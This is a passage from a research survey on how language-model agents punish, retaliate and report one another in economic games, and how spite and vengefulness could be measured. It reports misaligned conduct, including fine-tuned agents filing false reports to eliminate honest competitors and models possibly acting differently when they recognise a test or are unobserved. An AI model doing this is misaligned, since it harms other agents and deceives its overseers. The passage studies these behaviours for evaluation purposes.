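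Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used a game in which revenge was easier. Each group consisted of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They played ten rounds, and punishment had the same price as in Ann's game. The prompts included a history of contributions and punishments. In one published explanation from the first round, Mixtral chose not to punish because doing so "may initiate a cycle of retaliation".

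This is weak evidence that the model would have treated a feud as a risk without prompting. Everyone had contributed in that round, so there was no complete free rider to fine. The agent had also played earlier games, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson for the players after each one. Claude's instructions included the example that indiscriminate punishment "creates destructive cycles", so Mixtral may have picked up the idea from a lesson.

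Another published explanation comes from a Qwen agent that had received no lessons. In the last round, it wrote that others had punished it heavily although it had contributed about the average amount. It then decided to contribute nothing, because there were no later rounds in which to benefit from cooperating. The earlier fines had not persuaded it to keep contributing once the threat was gone.

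Making cooperation easier could also lower payoffs. When Madmoun and Lahlou let each player send a one-word message, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent of the maximum, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Higher contributions should have raised payoffs, so the loss must have come from punishment. They report that agents who signalled that they would cooperate were exploited and punished. In another version, where each contributed token was worth much more to the group, messages raised both contributions and payoffs.

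Newer models retaliate in a different sense, by refusing to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games without a punishment stage. When partners changed every round, the models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

This resembles bystander punishment, because the partner had defected against somebody else. But the newer models almost always defected in single-round games, and defecting usually earned them more in the current round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which is hard to explain as reciprocity. Punishment that lowered the punisher's own payoff would be better evidence of retaliation.

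### The rules agents choose

People often leave enforcement to institutions instead of punishing offenders themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested what rules language models would choose for their own group. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played a public goods game, a trading game or a resource-gathering game on a grid. Every ten turns, each copy could propose up to two rule changes, and a majority vote decided which ones the group adopted.

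Niranjani and colleagues report that agents in 30 runs never proposed paying to punish one another. The researchers also had a language model write and revise rules from outside the game and keep the versions that scored well. For the public goods game, this search produced rules that required every agent to contribute all 10 of its tokens and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who had contributed less, with at most one such punishment per round.

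In 29 of the 30 runs by Niranjani and colleagues, the agents adopted some kind of administrative penalty, such as an automatic deduction for contributing too little. The simulation did not carry out these penalties, so a group could adopt one without affecting anybody's earnings. The agents apparently accepted penalties but did not ask any agent to pay for imposing them, which suggests something narrower than the paper's conclusion that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members.

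The figure of 30 also overstates the evidence. Only the ten runs of the public goods game included an action designed for costly punishment, although agents on the grid could attack and steal. The outside search may also have been steered toward punishment, because the instructions for judging its rules included a question about whether they used punishment strategically. The instructions for the agents' own deliberations did not mention punishment, though the rules of the public goods game did.

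In the public goods game, groups with the evolved rules scored 0.472 on a scale that combines wealth, survival and lack of conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that made their own rules and 0.336 for groups without any. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to punishment, but the scores imply that agents with the evolved rules spent practically nothing on fines. They had instructions to contribute everything, and if they all obeyed, there was nobody to punish. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the instruction to contribute may have been enough by itself. Testing the same rules without the punishment clause would separate these explanations.

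The evolved rules also enforced contributions when contributing was wasteful. Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that the pot returned only 0.75 tokens in total for each token contributed. Agents with the evolved rules then scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for those that made their own rules and 0.513 for those without rules.

Agents can also agree on penalties that transfer payoffs instead of destroying them. In one version of their games, Tewolde and colleagues let the models propose and vote on binding contracts, under which one player pays another depending on what each does. A contract could require a defector to compensate a cooperator, for example. With contracts, average payoffs were 80 percent of the way from universal defection to full cooperation, compared with 7 percent in the plain games and 59 percent when the same players met repeatedly. Unlike the administrative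 penalties, these payments were automatic, so no player had to volunteer to enforce them.

These experiments differ from simulations in which researchers assign punishment as a role. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, for instance, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) told some agents to punish defectors and anyone who failed to punish defectors. Such a simulation can show how a population with these punishers develops, but not whether a model would choose to punish without being told to.

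### Reporting a rival

An agent may not need to give up its own resources to punish others if it can report them to an authority. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or fished in a shared lake. All agents had rules to follow, such as not making deceptive claims, and could report others for breaking them. The simplest system removed an agent as soon as any other agent reported it.

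Half of the agents were copies of Qwen3-Next-80B that the researchers had trained further on bad advice and insecure code. This training had nothing to do with the simulations, but it made the agents more likely to break the rules. The other half had similar training on good advice and secure code.

The badly trained agents filed many false reports against agents that had followed the rules, so the system removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers in the marketing and chatbot simulations. Nobody had told the badly trained agents to misuse the reports, but in some of their written reasoning they described reporting as a way to eliminate competitors.

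In the fishing simulation, by contrast, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, honest or not, but a fishing agent has a particular reason to remove those that overfish. Agents whose prompts told them to win at all costs were less discriminating, and their false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

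Under the simplest system, reporters give up nothing and could remove a rival, so these reports are not costly punishment and don't require spite. They are closer to the punishment in Rand and Nowak's model, where players protect themselves against competitors. Removal also prevents the target from retaliating.

Ye and Steinhardt tried four ways to make false reports less effective. The table shows how well each system distinguished rule-breakers from rule-abiding agents in the simulations with badly trained agents. Higher scores are better, and random removal would score 1.

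| How the system handled reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checked, and removed agents whose reports failed | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Gave less weight to unreliable reporters | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Did the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

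A small language model did the checking. The last two systems also kept a reliability score for every reporter. Without growing penalties, the score is

(2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, and the system checks an accusation only when the accusers' scores add up to at least 2/3. After one valid and two false reports, an agent's score is 3/6, or 0.5. With growing penalties and a penalty factor of 3, the two false reports count as 3 and 6, so the score falls to 3/13, or 0.23. An agent with that record can no longer trigger a check by itself, and it can't easily restore its score by mixing true reports with false ones.

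The researchers tested each system in twelve settings, each pairing one of the three simulations with one of four kinds of badly behaved agent. The system with growing penalties came first or second in eleven of the twelve. Removing agents whose reports failed worked best in five of the six settings where the prompts hinted at or demanded false reports. But this method also removed honest agents that had made a mistake, and it did worse than random removal with the badly trained chatbots.

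## Whether made-up costs mean anything to a language model

When Ann pays 5 tokens to fine Dan, she goes home with less money, so economists treat the fine as evidence of what she wants. A language model in her place only reads that it has lost 5 tokens. It can't spend tokens on anything, so it may have given up nothing it cares about. In that case, its fines are more like a person's answers to a hypothetical question, and a model that punishes whatever the price isn't necessarily vindictive.

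### Ten costs for the same punishment

If the stated cost means nothing to a model, raising it should not change how often the model punishes. *Outraged AI*, by Hao Liu and colleagues, tested this with 4,068 model agents and 1,159 people. Two players have earned 30 points together, and one of them divides the points, with splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. A bystander with 10 points can then pay to wipe out everything the divider kept. The cost varies from 0 to 9 points, which makes 60 combinations of split and cost.

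The models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They date from January 2024 to May 2025, so all are now old. Each agent's prompt gave the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant.

All four models punished more often than people did. At average levels of unfairness and cost, o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models mostly accepted a 15–15 split but punished almost every time the split was 16–14 or more unequal. Their restraint at 15–15 suggests they weren't punishing out of indiscriminate spite, because some of those trials let them heavily reduce a fair divider's payoff at no cost to themselves.

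Raising the cost of punishing by about 3 points also cut people's odds of punishing by more than half. The language models generally responded less to cost, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. The table gives estimates from a statistical model of how strongly the cost and the participant's reported emotion pushed decisions towards punishment (positive) or away from it (negative).

| Participants | Higher cost | Stronger emotion |
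|---|---|---|
| People | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.14 | 0.08 |

The reasoning models were closer to people in their response to cost, but not in their response to emotion. These scores measure a factor's weight in predicting decisions, not price elasticity, so they can't be compared with the human demand curves.

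A weak response to cost doesn't prove that the cost meant nothing to the model. Even at a cost of 9 points, removing a mildly unfair divider's 16 points takes only 0.56 points for each point removed. A model that would give up as much as 0.7 points per point removed would punish at every cost on offer and so look insensitive to cost. To find where such a model stops punishing, the experiment would need costs greater than the harm done.

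The emotion questions also make it harder to compare people with models. In the main experiment, all participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before they decided. When Liu and colleagues left the ratings out, both people and models punished less. The ratings raised punishment more in three of the models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. Answering arithmetic questions in the same format did not raise punishment among people.

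Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to decide. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written down a strongly negative feeling is more likely to write an angry decision next, because angry people in its training text often make such decisions. The ratings also made the responses less sensitive to cost, so the questionnaire probably produced part of the gap between models and people.

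The human participants didn't give up much either. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost a little over one US cent. People who respond to a loss that small may be responding mostly to the number, as a model would have to.

In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same game on five models and 54 people, with dollars instead of points. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unfair divisions at almost any cost. LLaMA-3-8B punished often, and the cost and degree of unfairness made little difference. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished at all. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 behaved most like people, whereas GPT-3.5 behaved least like them in *Outraged AI*. This reversal suggests that the prompts matter a great deal.

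Newer models also buy punishment readily. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a study of eleven models, players bought punishment in a median of 97 percent of runs, but the price did not vary.

### The same game in bigger numbers

A model that treated costs as an economist does would respond to their relative size and ignore the units. In Ann's game, a point costs 1 token and removes 3, so by the spite formula she punishes if 3*s* − 1 is positive. If every number in the game were ten times larger, the condition would be that 30*s* − 10 is positive, and she would still punish when *s* exceeds one third.

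In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat games as equivalent when only the scale of the penalties differs. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each tried to keep its own penalties low. The basic penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, and the researchers multiplied all four by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games in five languages.

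| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew. Averaging the five models would hide much of this because some of the changes cancel out.

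The biggest changes came at the low end, where the penalties were fractions. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales.

Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Models rarely see fractional payoffs in training and may process them differently. The story about a criminal interrogation stays the same when the penalties change, so it may influence the models more when the penalties are small. Developers' training could also contribute, as could a distorted imitation of how people react to high stakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

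Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported, in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, that how much GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large cooperated depended on the size of the payoffs. They tested only three payoff scales.

None of these games included punishment, but the same problem could distort a demand curve. If an experimenter raises the cost of a fine from 0.5 to 5 tokens, a model may react to the change from a fraction to a whole number. A better test would vary the price at several scales and check whether the curves match.

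### Real and hypothetical stakes

People also respond to stakes. Han and colleagues describe the effects as usually modest, mostly in one direction within a given game, and clearest when the sums are large relative to income. In gambles, people avoid risk more as the amounts rise, especially when the money is real. Hypothetical questions can also exaggerate punishment. In the Miami experiment, they did so for people online who imagined witnessing the theft, but not clearly for students who imagined it.

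The stakes given to language models are nearly always hypothetical, and mentioning money often has little effect. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models tasks such as addition and sudoku. The models got 68.1 percent right when told there was no pay and 68.6 percent when promised $0.50 per correct answer. The promise did not improve their work, but money could still influence how a model chooses between options, even if it already performs tasks as well as it can.

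*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistent language models' choices were with pursuing a single goal. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt barely changed GPT's consistency, but making the stakes 10 to 1,000 times larger substantially reduced Qwen's.

A model's choices can depend on what it is told the stakes are. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble. In some versions, the tokens determined how many processor cores an AI system would receive, how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person would get. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one of these consequences, nearly always by becoming more cautious. For example, when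 each token was worth $10 to a person, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted a sure amount 0.67 tokens smaller than it otherwise did in place of a gamble worth about 10 tokens on average.

No model received processor cores, so these results show only that models respond to described consequences. Models can reproduce the human reaction to high stakes even when they have nothing at stake. As the average value of a hypothetical gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10 to 24 percent.

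### Tilli's objections to toy games

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues more broadly that simple games played by current models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings.

Part of her argument is that the classic games are so well known that they probably appear in models' training data. This is a plausible explanation of the jump between 15–15 and 16–14, since a model trained on descriptions of the bystander game would have learned to associate it with punishing unfairness. Liu and colleagues compare the pattern to a learned rule that models apply largely regardless of circumstances. An unfamiliar game with the same payoffs would be a fairer test.

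She also objects that models react to wording that doesn't affect the structure of the game. The payoff-scaling results support her, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that renaming a fine changes how much Qwen models contribute. But some newer models react less to wording, at least in simple gambles. When Mikaelson and colleagues reworded one gamble in dozens of ways, the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed, while those of Claude Opus 5 varied more. The researchers suspect that the steadier models simply calculate which option is worth more on average.

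This bears on another of Tilli's objections, that models don't pursue goals consistently enough for their cooperation or defection to show strategic intention. A model that reliably maximises its tokens is pursuing a goal, though a narrow one, and in a one-off game it should never spend tokens to punish anybody. If it does, something other than the token count must be guiding it, so its punishment is more informative than an erratic model's.

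Models may recognise the game as a test and behave differently because of it, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Rewording the game doesn't help much, because anonymous players with tokens look like an experiment whatever they are called. A model that recognises the test also has little reason to treat the cost as real.

Tilli proposes using many different tasks to measure properties of agents, such as spite or a readiness to punish on others' behalf. Games would then test whether agents with those properties behave as predicted. This approach depends less on any one familiar game, but each task still needs a cost that the agent takes seriously.

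### Predicting behaviour without knowing what a model feels

One reply is that nobody needs to know whether a model minds losing tokens. Economists infer preferences from choices, and a regular response to stated costs can predict a model's next choice whatever causes it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, first checking whether a model's choices are consistent enough to describe as maximising something, and only then estimating what. The study also trained a model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and the model's choices matched them closely.

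The reply works only if the model responds to made-up costs in a regular way. Its demand for punishment should fall as the price rises, stay the same when all the amounts grow by the same factor, and carry over to a different game with the same price. GPT-3.5 failed the first test in *Outraged AI*, and the newer models' demand for punishment remains largely untested.

Even if a model responds consistently to costs, its responses may predict only what it does when a prompt states the cost as a number. An agent doing real work is more likely to face lost time, a shrinking budget or an unfinished task. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models' answers about gambles may not predict what they do as agents, and the same caution applies to answers about fines.

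### Making the cost bind

Experimenters could instead make punishment use up something the agent needs. Suppose an agent can generate 10,000 tokens, meaning units of text rather than game money, and needs about 6,000 of them for a task at the end. Before the task, it can use some of its tokens to punish a free rider. If punishing takes 1,000 or 3,000 tokens, the agent has enough left for the task, but if it takes 5,000, the agent does not. An agent that cares about finishing and plans ahead should punish much less often at 5,000 tokens than at 3,000. If it still punishes at 5,000, it has given up the task to do so.

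An agent that buys punishment may also just have planned badly. In *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), models had to share one budget among six problems, and their accuracy fell from the first problem to the last. When the budget was tight, the most common reason for missing a problem that fit within it was that the models had spent it on other problems. An experimenter should therefore also offer the agent something useless at the same price. An agent that buys only punishment has shown a preference, because a poor planner would buy both.

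Training can reduce the planning problem. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, 2026) found that agents kept to their budgets much better after training that penalised overspending, even with budgets they had not seen. But this training also teaches the agent to save, so the test would no longer show how the original model weighs punishment against its task.

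Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a simulation with a binding cost. Five small models, including Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3.5-9B, earned energy by answering questions and spent it on every token they generated:

energy spent = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters).

A 4-billion-parameter model would use 30 units of energy to write 1,000 tokens and would earn 200 for answering an easy question. An agent that ran out of energy could do nothing more unless another agent donated some.

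In one variant, agents could also sabotage others by giving up a little energy, and they rarely did. This is encouraging, but testing a single small amount isn't enough to plot a demand curve, and sabotage isn't necessarily punishment. The prompts also told agents that staying active was their main aim, which may explain why energy mattered to them. They didn't always put their own energy first, since some agents revived others and were deactivated as a result when the goal was the group's total energy.

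Tedious work is another possible cost. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, then made them do the version they chose. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, and the gap was larger in more capable models. An experimenter could therefore require a model to do 10, 40 or 160 temperature conversions to impose a fine. The model would actually have to do the work, but a model trained to be helpful might not treat it as a sacrifice.

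*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) had Claude models weigh coins against topics they preferred, and acknowledges that it isn't obvious what the costs meant to the models. Requiring work instead of coins avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter can see from the model's other choices whether it tries to avoid the work.

Finally, the cost could fall on the person the agent works for. Five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested distinguished between gambling for themselves, for another AI and for a person, and all five were at least as cautious for the person as for anyone else. A fine paid from a user's account may therefore restrain a model more than one paid from its own imaginary tokens. But such a fine would measure how freely the model spends someone else's money, not what the model would give up itself.

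No published experiment appears to have varied the cost of punishment for a language model where that cost constrains the model in any of these ways.

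## Punishment patterns that would mark an AI agent as prone to conflict

An AI agent that fines free riders may help a group cooperate, but one that retaliates against justified fines may ruin that cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* therefore gives punitiveness as an example of a tendency that can help cooperation or contribute to conflict, depending on the context. Counting an agent's fines won't show which effect to expect.

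### Sanctioning, spite and vengefulness

The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of agent properties, which came out of a 2025 workshop, includes upholding norms by sanctioning others, "positional preferences" (spite and a wish to end up better off than others), and exploitability (how easily others can take advantage of the agent). The Foundation doesn't claim that any of these properties is good or bad in itself, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people deploy it.

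The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering from advanced AI, is more worried about spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition includes vengefulness, a motive to harm those who have wronged the agent or broken a norm. It excludes punishment used only as a means, for example to deter free riding. The paper uses the term "generalized spite" for the narrower sense, a desire for others to lose regardless of what they did.

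Spite makes conflict more likely because it makes fighting more attractive. Suppose a fight would cost an agent 10 tokens and its opponent 30. By the spite formula, the fight changes the agent's utility by 30*s* − 10. That is a loss of 10 for an agent with no spite, a loss of 4 if *s* is 0.2, and a gain of 5 if *s* is 0.5. An agent with an *s* of 0.5 would therefore rather fight than accept a settlement that leaves both sides as they are.

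Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. A spiteful agent may get its way more often because others believe it will accept large losses in a fight. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, harming rivals improves an agent's chances as much as doing well does. An agent that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of retaliating when it gains them nothing. And a tendency that was useful in training may spread to situations where it isn't. Suggested remedies include selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data.

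These are hypotheses about training, and Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI system whose goals had gone wrong in other ways. They want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so they call for tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment.

### Seven things to observe

The table lists seven features of an agent's punishment that an experimenter could measure, with a warning sign for each. Two of these signs, escalating and prolonging harm to both sides, count as conflict-proneness by definition. The other five are inferred from experiments on people and may not hold for language models.

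| What to observe | Warning sign | Likely reading | Main confounder | Inferred from human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent punishes | It fines cooperators as much as free riders, or more | Spite, rivalry or do-gooder derogation | The model writes larger numbers beside larger contributions | Yes |
| Punishment before any provocation | It pays to harm someone who has done nothing | Spite or rivalry | The task looks like a contest, or offers nothing else to do | Yes |
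| Reply to a deserved fine | It fines the punisher and keeps free riding | Revenge, or an attempt to deter enforcement | The agent has a different idea of what is fair | Yes |
| Size of the reply | Its reply ratio is above 1 | Escalation | The ratio differs between points and tokens | No |
| Response to price, by target | It keeps paying to harm cooperators as the price rises | A strong motive to harm them | Made-up costs mean nothing to the model | Yes |
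| Change when unobserved | It harms cooperators more in private | Only fear of consequences restrains it | The model recognises a test | Yes |
| Stopping | It keeps punishing a target who now cooperates | Prolonging the conflict | The old offence is still in the prompt | No |

The worrying change would be an agent destroying more of a stranger's money when it can hide doing so, as people did in the joy-of-destruction game. A model that suspects it is being tested may never show this change. A drop in punishment when nobody is watching isn't a warning sign in itself. The GPT-4o agents that Cross and colleagues tested punished selfishness less in private, as people do.

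Wording can affect every row. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* used four names for the same fine, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a similar check for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. This second check keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the agent's persona, the format of the agent's memory and the description of the game, with 30 simulations for each version. A warning sign that appears in only one version is weak evidence that the agent is prone to conflict.

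Software can also create a false warning sign. In that prisoner's dilemma, the program records a defection if it can't read the model's answer after one retry, so an unreadable answer after a partner's defection would look like retaliation. Counting unreadable answers as zero punishment, as the Qwen experiment did, could hide a real warning sign. Experimenters should therefore report unreadable answers separately.

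### Three agents with six points each

Suppose that three targets contributed 0, 10 and 20 tokens, and that each of three agents spends 6 punishment points on them. The targeting slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits points received against contributions:

slope = sum of (contribution − average contribution) × points ÷ sum of (contribution − average contribution)².

The average contribution is 10, so the denominator is 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. For an agent that spends everything on the free rider, the numerator is −10 × 6 = −60, and the slope is −60/200 = −0.3.

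| Points to the target who gave 0 | Points to the target who gave 10 | Points to the target who gave 20 | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | +0.3 |

A slope of −0.3 means that each extra token a player contributes reduces the expected fine by 0.3 points. An agent with a positive slope fines players more when they contribute more. None of the sixteen human pools did this on average, but some of the Qwen models did.

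Even in this small example, the slope is of little use without the total. Points assigned to the middle target don't affect the slope, because that target gave exactly the average. The slope would be zero for an agent that fined only the middle target, one that never fined anybody, or one that gave all three targets the maximum of ten points.

A steeper negative slope isn't necessarily better either. Five points against the free rider give a slope of −0.25 and ten points give −0.5. In Ann's game, five points from a single punisher already make free riding unprofitable, so the other five only add damage. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, another document from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses "punitiveness" only for disproportionately large punishment of wrongdoers, and separates it from norm enforcement and deterrence. By that definition, an agent that punishes only wrongdoers is still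 punitive if it punishes them disproportionately.

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, tested how severely language models would punish. They wrote or generated scenarios in which someone had broken an agreement or caused unjustified harm, and offered the models a harsh, a proportionate and a lenient punishment. Larger versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions were more likely to choose the proportionate one. When the researchers asked one of these, text-davinci-003, for advice in open conversation, it recommended the lenient punishment in 7 of 9 dialogues. The models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. Its weakness is that people disagree about severity. In a sample of 20 generated punishment scenarios, the researchers disagreed with the hired reviewers' approval 30 percent of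 the time, and half of the reviewers' errors were about whether a punishment was lenient.

### Revenge or spite

None of the three slopes shows whether the agent was taking revenge. The agent that spent all 6 points on the most generous target may have been retaliating for an earlier fine from that person. The agent that spread its points evenly may have received a fine from each of the three targets. Even the agent that fined only the free rider may have had a personal grudge against that player.

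Spite fits all three patterns too. In the spite formula, a point adds the same utility whoever loses the tokens, so a spiteful agent with 6 points to spend is indifferent to how it divides them. Its choices might average to a flat slope over many trials, but a single trial could produce any of the three patterns.

A trial in which nobody has fined the agent or can do so later separates revenge from spite. A vengeful agent then has no reason to punish, while a spiteful agent has as much reason as before. An experimenter can follow this with trials in which one randomly chosen target has fined the agent and the prompt identifies that target. Each entry below gives the punishment points the agent is predicted to assign to the targets who contributed 0, 10 and 20.

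| Who has fined the agent | Revenge | Spite | Do-gooder derogation | Norm enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | Any split of 6 | 0, 0, 6 | 6, 0, 0 |
| The target who gave 0 | 6, 0, 0 | Any split of 6 | 0, 0, 6 | 6, 0, 0 |
| The target who gave 20 | 0, 0, 6 | Any split of 6 | 0, 0, 6 | 6, 0, 0 |

Three of the four motives can produce the slope of +0.3 when the most generous target imposes the fine, and revenge is indistinguishable from norm enforcement when the free rider imposes it. The trials therefore have to vary who imposes the fine independently of the contributions.

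The agent should also face trials in which a computer, not a player, takes the same amount from it at random. If it punishes just as much afterwards, it may be responding to any mention of a loss. A separate test for rivalry should make the agent give up one token for each token it removes, so that punishing can't widen its lead. Ramamoorthy and colleagues designed one of their three menus to keep the gap between the model and its peer constant, which serves the same purpose.

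Apparent revenge may also be a calculated attempt to prevent further fines. In principle, the last round distinguishes the two motives, because a vengeful agent still has a reason to punish when there is nothing left to deter. But the agent has to understand that the game is ending. The Qwen models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet didn't start defecting when the prompt announced the final round. Chan and colleagues likewise found that describing an interaction as one-off or endlessly repeated made no significant difference to GPT-3. Punishment in the last round is better evidence of vengefulness in the newer models that Affonso tested, which did stop cooperating at a known end.

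Macé and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning behind a punishment as well. A language model used to identify the motive from that reasoning may be too charitable. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B to explain why an employee had reported colleagues' misconduct or kept quiet about it. The model mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 0 to 1 percent of its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model mentioned such a motive in 55 to 93 percent of its answers.

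The story has no correct answer, so the people may have been too suspicious. But the pattern is still a drawback here, because a judge that notices malice only when the text describes a grudge would tend to recognise revenge and miss unprovoked spite.

### Whether the punishment stops

How often an agent resumes cooperation after its opponent does so shows whether it can end a quarrel. Two common measures of behaviour in repeated games, the rates of retaliation and forgiveness, don't show this. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts a retaliation when a player defects right after the opponent defects, and a forgiven defection when the player cooperates instead. With only two possible moves, each rate determines the other. An agent that retaliates once and then makes peace can have the same retaliation rate as one that never cooperates again.

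*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests this by changing one player's choices during a game. Each of two players picks an amount, and a larger amount reduces the other's profit. In round 6, the experimenters raised one player's amount to 5.625, and the other player responded with 5.0. In round 7, they lowered it to 2.5, and the other player returned to 3.75. The paper calls the response retaliation, but it was mild. By the paper's profit formula, both players would choose 5.0 if each cared only about its own profit, and the responding player gave up less than half a percent of the profit it could have made that round.

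A former offender may also apologise before behaving any better. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes one version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a past defector has apologised and another in which the defector has cooperated for two rounds to rebuild trust. An agent that stops punishing only in the second case is harder to fool. An agent that keeps punishing in both cases may be vengeful, or may be giving too much weight to an old defection. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links longer recall to weaker cooperation in language-model agents, so an experimenter should repeat the trial with a shorter history before calling the agent vengeful.

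### Threats that nobody triggers

Suppose one of two agents takes Ann's place in her group. The first would punish a free rider once, with five points. The second would assign ten points in that round and every round after it. If everyone contributes 20 tokens in every round, the agents' records and their groups' net efficiency are identical. But if Dan contributes nothing in the first of ten rounds, perhaps by mistake, the first agent's response destroys 20 tokens and the second agent's destroys 400.

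Macé and colleagues point out that training may fail to reveal the difference in the same way. Their example is a grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then punishes forever. If all the agents in training cooperate because of this threat, no agent ever carries it out, so training never penalises its harshness.

An experimenter can expose such a threat by making a player defect, as in the profit game, and varying the size of the offence and whether it was an accident. It is easier to ask the agent in advance what it would do, as Falk and colleagues asked people, but the agent may then act differently.

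Macé and colleagues also propose searching systematically for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses to them in training. Such a search can show that a harsh response is possible, but not how common it is. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog about the company's searches for failures, researchers warn that differences between models may partly reflect which scenarios the team happened to find.

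### The case against an agent that never punishes

An agent that never punishes would pass most of the tests in the table, as would one that cooperates with everyone and lets them exploit it. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that hardly anyone would deploy such an agent, and wants tests to distinguish cooperativeness from exploitable altruism.

*SODE* (2026) proposes two measures. One compares how often an agent cooperates with generous partners and with extortionate ones. The other is

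drop = cooperation rate after mutual cooperation − cooperation rate after the partner exploited the agent.

If an agent cooperates 90 percent of the time in the first situation and 20 percent in the second, its score is the drop of 70 percentage points. An agent that always cooperates and one that always defects both score zero, so the score has to be accompanied by the overall cooperation rate.

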